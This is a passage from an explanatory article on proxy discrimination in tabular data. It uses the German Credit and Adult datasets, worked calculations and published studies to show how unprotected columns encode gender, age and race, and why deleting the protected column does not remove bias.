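# Proxy discrimination in tabular data: how unprotected features encode gender, age and other protected attributes

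## Protected attributes, proxies and two example datasets

Proxy discrimination is unequal treatment of groups of people based on a stand-in for an attribute such as gender or race. A lender, employer or computer model does not use the attribute itself but relies on something that varies with it, such as a postcode, and one group is treated worse as a result.

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a statistical model fitted to a table of past borrowers, with columns for income, savings, employment, housing, gender and age. The lender deletes gender and age before fitting the model, but women still receive lower scores than men on average, and applicants in their twenties receive lower scores than applicants in their fifties. Women in the table earn less than men and few young people own a home, so a model that gives higher scores for income and home ownership still scores the groups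 differently. Researchers call the policy of removing protected attributes from a model's inputs and doing nothing more "fairness through unawareness".

Studies of real lending disagree about how often this happens. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021) describes work by Kelley and Ovchinnikov, who studied lending by financial-technology companies (fintechs) and found that leaving out gender data made gender discrimination worse. They attribute this partly to the deletion's effect on which derived columns modellers build and which algorithm they choose. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) found the opposite pattern in one database of retail borrowers. Statistical tests rejected the hypothesis of fairness when a scoring model used gender as an input, but most models passed without it. Gaps in lending are also hard to trace to a model. In the interviews behind *Mindsets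 and Management* (2025), fintechs that assess credit with machine learning reported making more and larger loans to men, although interviewees saw women repay more reliably. Only some of that gap can come from the scoring, because women also applied less often and had more trouble with the apps. A lender that deletes a protected attribute still has to measure how much the remaining columns reveal about it.

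A **protected attribute** is a personal characteristic, such as gender, age or race, that law or policy forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. The list varies from place to place. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, compared six human rights declarations and charters with US lending law and EU hiring law. Sex or gender appears on all eight lists and age on only four, though both are on the US lending list and in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Marital status appears only on the US lending list. Property or wealth is on five of the six human rights lists, yet credit models routinely use it as an ordinary input. Whether a column is protected therefore depends on the rules that govern the decision and can't be determined from the data.

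An **unprotected feature** is any column other than a protected attribute that a model may use as input. A **proxy** is an unprotected feature, or a set of them, that allows someone to infer a protected attribute better than by guessing from its base rate, the share of each group in the whole table. If 60% of the rows are men, always guessing "man" is right 60% of the time, and a column is a proxy for gender if its values allow more accurate guesses. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives US zip codes as a proxy for race. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include weak proxies, and a column can be a proxy even if nobody intended it to be one and the model doesn't use it. Redundant encoding, the presence of a protected attribute's information in other columns, can make deleting the protected attribute ineffective.

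Columns also differ in type, and the types of two columns determine which statistical measures can compare them. A **numeric** column holds measured quantities with meaningful differences, such as age in years, where the gap between 20 and 30 equals the gap between 30 and 40. An **ordinal** column holds ranked categories without fixed distances between them, such as job level, where skilled work ranks above unskilled work. A **nominal** column holds categories without any order, such as the purpose of a loan.

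The lender's model is a classifier, which sorts cases into classes, here good and bad credit risks. Its makers start from rows for which they already know the answer. The answer is the target variable, and its possible values are the class labels. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the estimated probability $p$ that a borrower is a bad risk depends on a weighted sum of the columns:

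$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the values in the borrower's row and $b_0$ to $b_k$ are the weights. A fitting procedure compares the estimated probabilities with the known labels and adjusts the weights until the mismatch stops shrinking. The lender can then compute $p$ for a new applicant and refuse the loan if $p$ is above a cut-off. A column gains weight whenever it reduces the mismatch, whether it measures the ability to repay or only correlates with gender.

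Labels can record an outcome, such as repayment, or an earlier human decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that used its past admission files in the 1980s to build a program for sorting applications. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, as the people who made the earlier selections evidently had.

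*A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination* (Criado, Ferrer and Such, 2020) describes direct discrimination as treating people differently because they belong to a protected group. Its description covers an employer who switches from refusing to hire women with young children to refusing candidates with a recent career break. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the intention, so the career-break rule could also be indirect discrimination even if the employer had never thought about mothers. The legal treatment of proxies also depends on other conditions, including the justifications that a decision-maker may offer.

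### German Credit

The public tables Adult and German Credit are standard examples in this field. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed the datasets that fairness researchers used between 2014 and 2021. They counted 118 uses of Adult, the most popular, and 35 of German Credit, the third most popular. Both tables record real people and include protected attributes, but they have defects that limit what researchers can conclude from them.

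German Credit comes from a regional bank in southern Germany and covers the years 1973 to 1975. The version most researchers know is *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets. It has 1,000 rows and 20 features, including the state of the checking account, the length, amount and purpose of the loan, savings, employment, property and housing. The task is to predict whether a person is a good credit risk (700 rows) or a bad one (300 rows). Age has its own column, a second column combines marital status with sex, and a third marks foreign workers. The dataset assigns a cost of 5 to classing a bad risk as good and a cost of 1 to the reverse. If $p$ is the probability that an applicant is a bad risk, granting a loan costs $5p$ on average and refusing it costs $1-p$, so a lender who follows these costs should grant a loan only if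 $p$ is below one in six.

Everyone in the table received a loan, although people usually describe the rows as applicants. Any women or young people whom the bank unfairly refused are therefore missing from the data. The label records whether the borrower kept to the contract. Bad loans make up 30% of the sample, far more than in the bank's normal business, so a model fitted to the table without a correction will overstate the risk of an ordinary applicant.

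The code table for the German Credit data, which translates the codes in each column into words, contains errors. The statistician Grömping published a correction in 2019, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) provides the data with corrected codes. The original entry reverses the foreign-worker codes, which would mean that fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German. This mistake does not affect the strength of any association, because it only swaps two labels.

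The 1994 code table assigns each value of "personal status and sex" to men only or to women only, and defines code A92 as a woman who is divorced, separated or married. In fact, A92 also covers single men, and widows have no clear place in any of the female categories. According to the corrected entry, "sex cannot be recovered from the variable". Better processing cannot recover it either, because the table has no other record of a borrower's sex.

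Researchers still infer applicants' sex from German Credit. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) counts 690 men and 310 women in the dataset, and *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) builds its male and female groups from the old code table. The 310 "women" include the rows with code A92, so they are a mix of women and single men in unknown proportions.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let $p_w$ be the true share of women among the rows labelled female and $q_w$ their share among the rows labelled male, and let $r_w$ and $r_m$ be the true rates of bad loans for women and men. If mislabelling had nothing to do with repayment, the gap between the two labelled groups would be

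$$(p_w - q_w)(r_w - r_m)$$

so the table would understate the real gap by a factor that nobody knows. The assumption is also doubtful. The men under the female label are the single ones, who may well differ from married men in age, housing and repayment, and some of what looks like a gender gap may be a difference in marital status. It could be too large or too small, or have the wrong sign.

Published gender figures for this table are still useful as worked examples of the calculations, but they are not evidence about women in the 1970s or now. They include the association strengths between protected and unprotected columns in *Modeling Implicit Bias with Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Nápoles, Grau and colleagues, 2021). The age column does not have the gender column's fault, so figures for age do describe the borrowers in the sample, though these were customers of one bank half a century ago.

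Grömping's correction also reclassifies four of the seven features that the 1994 entry lists as numerical, leaving only loan duration, loan amount and age as quantities. Three of the others, including the installment rate, are ranked bands of the original values, and the number of dependants has only two values. The loan amounts are the original Deutschmark figures after an unknown transformation that kept their order but changed the distances between them. Measures that depend on these distances, such as ordinary correlation, therefore describe the altered amounts.

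### Adult

UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) has 48,842 rows and 14 features. Each row describes a person who answered the US Census Bureau's Current Population Survey in March 1994, and the task is to predict whether that person's income was above $50,000 a year. Researchers usually treat age, sex and race as protected. The other features include numeric ones such as weekly working hours and nominal ones such as occupation. Education appears twice, once as a named level and once as a number. The "relationship" column includes the values "Husband" and "Wife", which nearly identify a married person's sex.

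Sex in Adult is self-reported and has no coding error like the one in German, so figures on how other columns vary with sex are evidence about the people in the table. Barry Becker, who extracted the data, kept only respondents over 16 with some income and some working hours, which is probably one reason why most of them are men. In the version that *Be Intentional About Fairness!* uses, women are 32.7% of the rows. Always guessing "man" would be right about 67% of the time, so a proxy for sex has to be more accurate than that.

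The task in the Adult dataset is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Nobody grants or refuses anything on that basis, and Fabris and colleagues call the task contrived. About 7% of the rows have missing values, people tend to under-report income in household surveys, and the Census Bureau capped the capital-gains column at $99,999 to protect respondents' identities.

The $50,000 income threshold also makes it misleading to compare a model's accuracy across groups. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the table to its source in the survey and rebuilt a slightly larger version with exact incomes. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Predicting "below $50,000" for every woman would therefore be right about 89% of the time. A standard logistic regression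 was 92.7% accurate on women and 85% accurate overall, but most of its apparent success with women comes from how few of them earned more than $50,000.

Ding and colleagues then moved the income threshold in steps from $6,000 to $70,000 and fitted a new model at each step. Accuracy changed substantially, as did two common measures of the gap between groups: the difference in how often the model predicts a high income, and the difference in how often it correctly identifies people who have one. Forcing the model to predict high incomes equally often for both groups reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. Findings about how unfairly a model treats women in Adult therefore depend largely on the one threshold that dataset uses.

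The choice of income threshold does not affect associations among Adult's features, such as the link between "relationship" and sex. Adult is therefore better for studying how columns encode sex than for measuring how much harm a model does with that encoding. Ding and colleagues released new tables for measuring harm, drawn from more recent census surveys and covering income, employment, health, transport and housing. The table that replaces Adult's income task has about 1.66 million people for 2018 alone, and researchers can choose other income thresholds.

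## How ordinary columns come to encode a protected attribute

Researchers use the term redundant encoding in two ways. It can mean that someone could infer the protected attribute from the other columns, or that a model works equally well with or without the attribute. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* and examine how well the other columns allow someone to infer the attribute. They don't rely on equal performance because it can occur without any encoding. For example, if gender has nothing to do with repayment, deleting it won't change how well a model predicts repayment, even when no other column is linked to gender.

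Whether a column acts as a proxy for a protected attribute is a matter of degree, and there is no agreed cutoff. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, sees no obvious way to determine how closely a column, or a set of columns, must correlate with a protected attribute before it becomes a concern.

### Where the information comes from

Most information about a protected attribute enters ordinary columns in one of four ways. A column's definition may nearly include the attribute, or the column may measure elapsed time, reflect how a society sorts people, or record earlier unequal treatment.

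Near-definition is the simplest of these. In Adult, the relationship values "Husband" and "Wife" are an example, but they cover only married people. Unmarried men and women share values such as "Not-in-family", so for them the relationship column is much weaker evidence of sex. The column also reveals marital status, which *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) treats as a protected attribute in Adult, along with age, sex, race and region. Deleting the marital status column does little to remove this information while the relationship column still contains "Husband" and "Wife". A national identity number that contains the date of birth encodes age in the same way.

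Age also leaks through any column that counts years, because nobody can have worked or borrowed for longer than they have been old enough to do so. Someone with 25 years of credit history is probably over 40. A short history doesn't rule out any age, since a 55-year-old may have started a new job last month. German Credit records both time with the present employer and time at the current residence. The highest employment band starts at seven years, so the column can separate the youngest borrowers from the rest but can't tell a 40-year-old from a 60-year-old. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) trains its models on only five German Credit columns, and one of them is still the time at the current residence. The protected attribute in that study is gender, but a lender worried about age would have to look at the column again. Columns that count years would encode age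 even in a perfectly fair society, because the link comes from arithmetic and not from how anyone treats the old or the young.

Social sorting depends on the society. Women and men tend to work in different occupations, and the online textbook *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* gives occupation as an example of an unintended proxy for gender. Weekly hours are also a proxy for gender if mothers cut their paid work more often than fathers do. Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (2026) lists ZIP code, education, arrest history and employment pattern as features that can correlate strongly with race in the United States.

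The link may also pass through several steps. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that values punctual staff, where poorer employees live further from the city centre and are late more often because of traffic and trains. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, they will also tend to be late more often. A column that counts late arrivals would then carry information about origin, even though its name doesn't suggest it. A single occupation or postcode does not determine a person's group in the way "Husband" does, and the strength of the link varies between countries and decades. For example, the figures for occupation and sex in Adult describe the American labour market of 1994.

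Other columns record an institution's past decisions about a person, including any unequal treatment. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, warn that algorithms can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers in this way. For example, police officers who stop people with an immigrant background more often will also register more offences among them, as Zuiderveen Borgesius explains, so a column of past arrests partly measures police attention. Swisher describes a widely used American health-care algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores because it used past spending to measure need. Spending depends on how much care people managed to get as well as on how ill they were.

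Many columns combine several of these routes. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) point out in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* that a credit limit is a lender's past decision but also reflects income, family finances and earlier transactions. Gillis (2022) makes a related distinction in *The Input Fallacy*, an article on American fair-lending law. An input can differ between groups because their circumstances differ or because it measures some people badly. Credit scores, for instance, count certain kinds of repayment but often leave out rent paid on time. Gillis thinks many inputs combine both problems, but the distinction still affects what a lender can do. It could verify income from several employers, so that people with irregular work look less risky than they do now, but it can't change what the employers pay.

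### How weak signals add up

"Husband" is easy to spot in the column names. Weak proxies are harder to find, and there may be hundreds of them. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when they wrote. One such fact is nearly useless for guessing someone's gender, but a browsing history contains many, which together can be informative.

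*Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025) describes a table of this kind for 4,248 American customers, with a column for each product category that contains 1 if the customer ever bought from it and 0 otherwise. The study uses these columns to predict gender, age, race and several facts about health and lifestyle.

A simplified version of such a table shows how fast weak signals can accumulate. Suppose half the rows are women and half are men, and each yes/no column is "yes" for 55% of women and 45% of men. Because gender and the column's values are both split evenly, the correlation between them equals the difference between the two shares, 0.10. Guessing "woman" for yes and "man" for no from one column is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

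With several columns, the guesser can combine the evidence by Bayes' rule. Before looking at any column, the odds of woman to man are 1 to 1. Each yes multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, or 11/9, and each no multiplies them by 9/11. This simple multiplication is valid if the columns are independent within each group, so that one answer from a woman gives no clue to her other answers. For a row with $k$ yeses among $n$ columns, the odds are

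$$\left(\frac{11}{9}\right)^{k-(n-k)} = \left(\frac{11}{9}\right)^{2k-n}$$

The best guess is "woman" when more than half the answers are yes, "man" when fewer than half are, and a coin toss when they tie. A row with 60 yeses and 40 noes has odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of a woman, although each answer shifts the odds only slightly.

The accuracy of this rule depends on how often a woman's count falls on the wrong side of the halfway mark. Her expected count is $0.55n$, which is $0.05n$ above the mark. The count also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 \times n}$, or about $0.497\sqrt{n}$. The distance from the mark, in standard deviations, is

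$$\frac{0.05n}{0.497\sqrt{n}} \approx 0.1005\sqrt{n}$$

By symmetry, men's counts lie the same distance below the mark on average. When $n$ is large, the counts follow a bell curve and the accuracy is approximately $\Phi(0.1005\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above its mean. For small $n$, adding up the exact probabilities is more accurate. The average distance from the mark grows in proportion to $n$ and the random scatter only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so with enough columns the guess is almost certain to be right.

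Real columns are rarely independent. Income, for example, affects where people live, what they buy and how much they save, so three columns on those subjects partly repeat one another. If every pair of columns has a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the standard deviation of the count becomes

$$\sqrt{0.2475\,n\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the scatter eventually grows in proportion to $n$, as the signal does, so the distance from the halfway mark levels off at $0.05/\sqrt{0.2475 \times 0.1}$, or about 0.32 standard deviations. This corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%.

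| Number of columns | Accuracy, independent columns | Accuracy, correlation of 0.1 between columns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 62% | 59% |
| 100 | 84% | 62% |
| 500 | 99% | 62% |

An unlimited number of these correlated columns would predict the protected attribute about as well as ten independent ones. If income is the shared cause, a woman with a typically male income will look like a man in one column after another, and adding more columns only measures her income again.

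The ceiling of 62% exists because all the columns in the example are alike. Suppose instead that half of 100 columns are true for 60% of women and 40% of men, the other half show no gender difference, and the correlation between columns is still 0.1. The average gap is the same as before, but accuracy rises to about 86%. The columns with no gender difference still reflect the shared cause, so subtracting the number of true values in them from the number in the other half cancels most of the variation from that cause and leaves the gender signal. With more columns of both kinds, accuracy again approaches 100%. Correlation between columns usually slows the gain in accuracy from adding columns, but whether it stops that gain depends on the table.

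In *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe protected attributes in large feature spaces as generally redundant given the other features. They make an exception for small tables whose makers chose the columns by hand to be roughly independent. The calculation is consistent with this exception. Twenty independent columns, the number of features in German Credit, would give only about 67% accuracy if each were as weak as in the example.

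The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020) that a model trained on large tables and denied the obvious proxies for a predictive attribute will use less intuitive ones. Swisher cites their article as showing that algorithmic systems can infer membership of protected groups with high accuracy. Cheng and colleagues looked for measurements to support such claims and found little empirical evidence.

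### Tests on real records

Cheng and colleagues ran their own test on the American Family Cohort, a collection of electronic health records from primary care practices across the United States. Of its 7.7 million patients, they kept the 5,178,620 who had a recorded surname and had reported their own race or ethnicity. About 75% of these patients were White, 13% Hispanic, 9% Black and 2% Asian. American Indians and Alaska Natives made up 0.5%, and Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders 0.2%.

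The baseline estimated race from names and addresses. Public tables give the racial make-up of people with a given surname. For example, about 71% of people named Smith are White and 23% are Black, while 93% of people named Lopez are Hispanic. Similar tables exist for first names and small neighbourhoods. The standard method multiplies these probabilities, much like the odds in the calculation above, and makes a similar assumption of independence. Cheng and colleagues also gave the probabilities to a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained it on 80% of the patients and tested it on the rest.

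They then added other columns in batches and trained a new forest each time. The batches covered

- age, gender, marital status and state of residence
- smoking and preferred language
- insurance and number of visits
- allergies, immunisations and vital signs
- 1,000 diagnosis codes and 55 types of medical procedure.

The full table had 1,232 columns, including markers for missing entries. Cheng and colleagues chose diagnosis codes that medical research or their own training data had linked to race, so the extra columns had a good chance of succeeding in the test.

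Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. For each racial group, the forest gives every patient a probability of belonging to it. Lowering the cut-off finds more of the group's members (higher recall), but usually reduces the share of selected patients who belong to the group (lower precision). The area summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores the group's share of the patients. Cheng and colleagues preferred this measure because more common ones can make a model look better than it is when one group is much larger than the others.

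Using all 1,232 columns instead of only names and addresses raised the score from 0.933 to 0.944 when every patient counted equally. When every racial group counted equally, giving small groups as much weight as the White majority, the score rose from 0.585 to 0.621. These gains are small for more than a thousand columns. In a version of the test that combined Asians and Pacific Islanders, switching from the standard formula to a random forest raised the patient-level score from 0.898 to 0.934 using the same names and addresses.

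Race also remained uncertain for many individuals. At a cut-off of 0.5, the forest using names and addresses identified 40% of the Black patients, and the forest using every column identified 44%. Among patients the second forest classed as Black, 79% were Black. The textbook prediction of near-certain recovery did not hold here, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the information in particular columns matters more than the number of columns.

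A small gain on top of names and addresses does not prove that health columns contain little about race, since they may contain much of the same information. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the test without names and addresses. The scores rose with every batch and approached the level of names and addresses alone, but never reached it. This second result is more relevant to a lender whose model uses neither names nor addresses. Many ordinary columns together can largely replace a strong proxy, even if their predictions are far from certain.

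The study covers only race and ethnicity in health records, and Cheng and colleagues say that it can't rule out strong redundant encoding elsewhere. Some of their columns were also sparse, so better records might reveal more. English appears as the preferred language of only 9% of patients, and fewer than 10% have immunisation records. The study also left out the few patients whom practices had recorded under several races.

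Gillis used Boston-area mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston to compare two ways of predicting whether a borrower was Black. One used the ordinary variables in a mortgage file, and the other used only the census equivalent of the ZIP code, the best-known proxy for race in the United States. The mortgage variables gave the more accurate prediction at nearly every cut-off. In one sentence, Gillis gives the ZIP areas the higher overall score, which contradicts the surrounding text and the description of the curves, so the size of the advantage is unclear. If the mortgage variables are the better predictor, a lender who removes only ZIP codes may be removing the weaker proxy.

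Cheng and colleagues found that addresses are highly informative, but they used much smaller neighbourhoods than ZIP areas and combined them with names.

Gillis also tested age, and this is one of the few such results for ordinary credit data. A model using all the other variables in the file predicted whether a borrower was above or below the median age for the Boston area with an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.84. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen member of the group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Marital status was easier to predict, with an AUC of 0.90. Splitting people at the median is a coarse test of age, and the inputs may have included other protected attributes, so these figures do not show how well the financial columns alone predict age or marital status.

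More recent studies have run similar tests on other kinds of data. *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) predicts age and sex from 20 features of financial transactions and concludes that both are strongly linked to the other features. *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025) predicts age from travel data, adding sets of features in steps as Cheng and colleagues did. A neural network's AUC for age was 0.840 with the first set and 0.850 after four more sets, and three other types of model gained between 0.008 and 0.022. Most of the signal the models could find was in the first set, much as in the health records.

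A recent test by Navya and colleagues found only a modest gender signal in the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. They trained two types of model to predict gender from the other columns, with and without personal ones such as age and marital status, and tried three ways of balancing the data. The highest AUC was 0.65. If the groups were equal in size and the models' scores followed bell curves, that would mean guessing gender correctly about 61% of the time, roughly as often as with ten of the weak independent columns in the calculation.

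The result shows that the table contains gender information, but the information is weak. Navya and colleagues nevertheless regard the result as proof that standard fairness audits miss structural bias. The financial columns alone predicted gender less well than the sets that included age and marital status. Among the financial columns, the credit limit and the most recent bill contributed most to the prediction. Among the personal columns, age contributed most, because the women and men in the sample had different age distributions. One protected attribute can therefore be a proxy for another, and a lender that deletes gender but keeps age leaves part of the gender information in place.

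## Why deleting the protected column leaves the bias in place

Fairness through unawareness is a definition of fairness as well as a policy. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) gives the usual version, under which an algorithm is fair as long as it makes no explicit use of protected attributes in its decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call the same idea anti-classification and write it as a condition. Let $x_u$ be the unprotected columns in a person's row $x$, and let $d(x)$ be the decision. Then

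$$d(x) = d(x') \quad \text{whenever} \quad x_u = x'_u$$

One fairness condition requires that two people with identical unprotected columns get the same decision, whatever their gender or age. Any model without protected columns meets this condition, but the condition doesn't limit how differently the model treats people whose unprotected columns differ. In Adult, a rule that gave every "Husband" a high score and every "Wife" a low one would satisfy it. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that until the 1960s, literacy tests in the United States kept African Americans from voting without referring to race.

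Deleting the protected columns, an approach called unawareness, is generally insufficient because the remaining columns can encode them (*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, 2025). Statisticians call the effect on the fitted model omitted-variable bias. According to *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018), it arises when the analysis leaves out a factor that affects the outcome and correlates with a factor that stays in. The fitting procedure then assigns part of the missing factor's effect to the remaining one. For linear regression, a short calculation gives the exact size of that part.

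### How much of a penalty returns

Suppose a lender's past scores came from loan officers who weighed each applicant's features and then took points off every woman. Let $z$ be 1 for women and 0 for men. The past score is

$$y = c + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k + bz$$

where $b$ is the penalty, say $-10$ points. Real scores also contain noise, but it does not change the argument as long as it has nothing to do with gender or the features. The lender now deletes $z$ and fits a linear regression to the past scores, choosing the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible.

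The regression can reproduce the feature part of the score exactly, because that part is already a weighted sum of the columns. It cannot reproduce $bz$, so it uses the closest substitute that the columns allow. This substitute, $\hat z$, is the prediction one would get by regressing gender on the features. The model's score is therefore

$$\hat y = c + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k + b\hat z$$

A man or woman whose row looks typically female has a $\hat z$ near 1 and loses almost the full 10 points.

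The average gap between women and men follows from two facts. For any quantity $v$, the difference between the women's average and the men's average equals $\mathrm{Cov}(v,z)/\mathrm{Var}(z)$. And the error $z-\hat z$ has no correlation with $\hat z$, since otherwise a different set of weights would have fitted better, so $\mathrm{Cov}(\hat z,z)=\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)$. The gap in $\hat z$ is then $\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)/\mathrm{Var}(z)$, which is R-squared, the share of the variance in gender that the features explain. With $\Delta_j$ for the difference between women's and men's averages on feature $j$, the gap in the model's scores is

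$$w_1\Delta_1 + \dots + w_k\Delta_k + bR^2$$

The first part is the gap due to the features, and the last term is the part of the old penalty that remains after the column is deleted. The same R-squared can also be used to detect proxies.

In the Adult dataset, the "relationship" column has a Cramér's V of 0.65 with sex, where Cramér's V measures association between nominal columns from 0 to 1. Squaring this gives an R-squared of about 0.42 for predicting sex from that column. If past scores had marked the women in this table down by 10 points, a model fitted to those scores without the sex column would still reproduce about 4.2 points of the gap from "relationship" alone. Adding columns cannot lower R-squared on the data used for fitting, so a model using all the remaining columns would reproduce at least as much.

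The other 5.8 points are missing from the gap because the model moves part of the penalty from women to men. Least squares preserves the average score of the whole table, so the model deducts as many points in total as the loan officers did. When "relationship" is the only column, $\hat z$ is the share of women in a person's category. A wife loses nearly all 10 points and a husband almost none, while a man in a mixed category such as "Not-in-family" loses several. Women make up 32.7% of the rows and lose 6.1 points on average, while men lose 1.9.

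A ten-row table in Žliobaitė's position paper *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* confirms the formula. In its invented society, employers pay 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. The five immigrants average 4 years of education and the five natives 6.6. A regression on education alone gives $602 + 128 \times \text{education}$, so it predicts 333 less for the average immigrant than for the average native. Education accounts for 260 of this gap (2.6 years at 100 each). The other 73 is the 500 penalty times 0.146, the R-squared between education and immigrant status.

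Žliobaitė concludes that deleting the protected column is likely to amplify discrimination. That is only partly true of this table. The average gap falls from 760 to 333, but the deduction for each missing year of education rises from 100 to 128, and it applies to immigrants more often than to natives. Some natives lose too. The native with one year of education earned 1,100 under the old rules and would get 730 from the model.

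The formula also helps explain why studies of real lending disagree about deletion. When the other columns predict gender poorly, deletion removes most of a penalty. Under the same simplifying assumptions, the weak gender signal that Navya and colleagues found in the Taiwanese credit card data corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.07, so only about 0.7 points of a 10-point penalty would return.

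### Why flexible models can recover more

A linear regression can only use a weighted sum of the columns. A more flexible model, such as a decision tree, can give each combination of values its own score. With enough data, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average past score of people with the same features:

$$\hat y(x) = f(x) + b\,P(z=1 \mid x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the feature part and $P(z=1 \mid x)$ is the share of women among people with features $x$. The formula for the gap stays the same, except that R-squared is now the share of the variance in gender explained by the best prediction from the features, linear or not. This share is at least as large as the linear one and can be much larger.

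Suppose every woman in a table works between 30 and 40 hours a week, half the men work 20 to 30 hours, and the other half work 40 to 50. If the hours are spread evenly within each range, both groups average 35 hours, and a linear regression of gender on hours has an R-squared of zero. A linear model therefore can't use hours to infer gender, and deleting the gender column removes the whole 10-point penalty. A decision tree can separate the women from the men with two cuts, at 30 and 40 hours, which brings back the full penalty.

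A small average gap can also hide a large effect on a few people. Sharma (2026), a researcher at the lender Upstart, points out in the fair-lending paper *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that a complex model can separate people on a single revealing value. Sharma's example is a yes/no column that is "no" for everyone outside the group and "yes" for some of its members. Suppose half the people in a table are women and 5% of the women have a "yes". These women lose the full 10 points. Everyone else loses about 4.9 points, because 48.7% of them are women. The average gap between women and men is only about a quarter of a point, but the women with a "yes" score 5.1 points lower than everyone else.

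Some fitting methods split the effect between the protected column and its proxy even before the protected column is deleted. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) gives an example with two columns that predict the outcome equally well. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives each column a weight of 0.5 when both are available and a weight of 1 when only one is. Lasso regression, which pushes some weights to exactly zero, may drop either column. If one column is gender and the other is a perfect proxy, half of gender's effect on the ridge model's prediction already comes through the proxy while gender is still in the table. A small change in the proxy's weight after gender is deleted is therefore poor evidence that the model was not using it as a proxy.

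In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of deleting gender from the Adult dataset on four types of model: logistic regression, a decision tree, gradient boosting (a sequence of small trees, each correcting the ones before it) and a neural network. They measured disparate impact, the rate at which a model predicts a high income for women divided by the rate for men. A value of 1 means equal rates, and some American courts and regulators have used 0.8 as a threshold for concern. Deleting gender left both this ratio and the models' accuracy almost unchanged, even though they had already removed strong redundancies between some of the columns.

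This is good evidence that deleting the gender column does not close the gap in the Adult dataset, but weaker evidence that a hidden gender penalty came back through proxies. The result would look the same if gender had added nothing to the prediction beyond what hours, occupation and the other columns gave.

### Biased labels and other differences between groups

The two parts of the formula correspond to different causes, and deleting gender affects only one of them. Suppose women's lower incomes account for 5 points of the gap in the lender's past scores and the penalty accounts for another 10, for a total of 15 points. Deleting gender reduces the gap to $5 + 4.2 = 9.2$ points, using the Adult figure for R-squared. If the loan officers had applied no penalty, the model would still show a gap of 5 points, and deleting gender would not change it.

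A lender who sees only the 9.2 points cannot tell these causes apart. To estimate the penalty, the lender needs the protected column, because the estimate is the weight on gender when the past scores are regressed on the features and gender together. Even then, the estimate is right only if the table contains every other reason for the scores. If the loan officers gave higher scores to applicants with guarantors, men had guarantors more often, and the table didn't include guarantors, the regression would count their effect as part of the penalty.

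Corbett-Davies and Goel use the term label bias for errors in the recorded outcome. Their example is arrest records, which partly measure police attention. A model that predicts arrests can therefore overstate the risk that Black people will reoffend, particularly for low-level crimes such as minor drug use. They see no easy solution, because arrests and convictions are usually the only record. Researchers often predict arrests for violent crime instead, which they believe are less prone to this error.

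Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal label bias either. Žliobaitė notes that accuracy measured on discriminatory data is flawed. If the lender checks the new model against more of the old scores, the model will look more accurate the more of the penalty it reproduces.

### What happens when researchers add the bias themselves

Experimenters can avoid this problem by deliberately corrupting the training data and leaving the test data unchanged. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* with five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. They trained logistic regression, random forests and support vector classifiers on the tables, and neural networks on the images. None of the models used the protected attribute as an input, so the study also tests fairness through unawareness.

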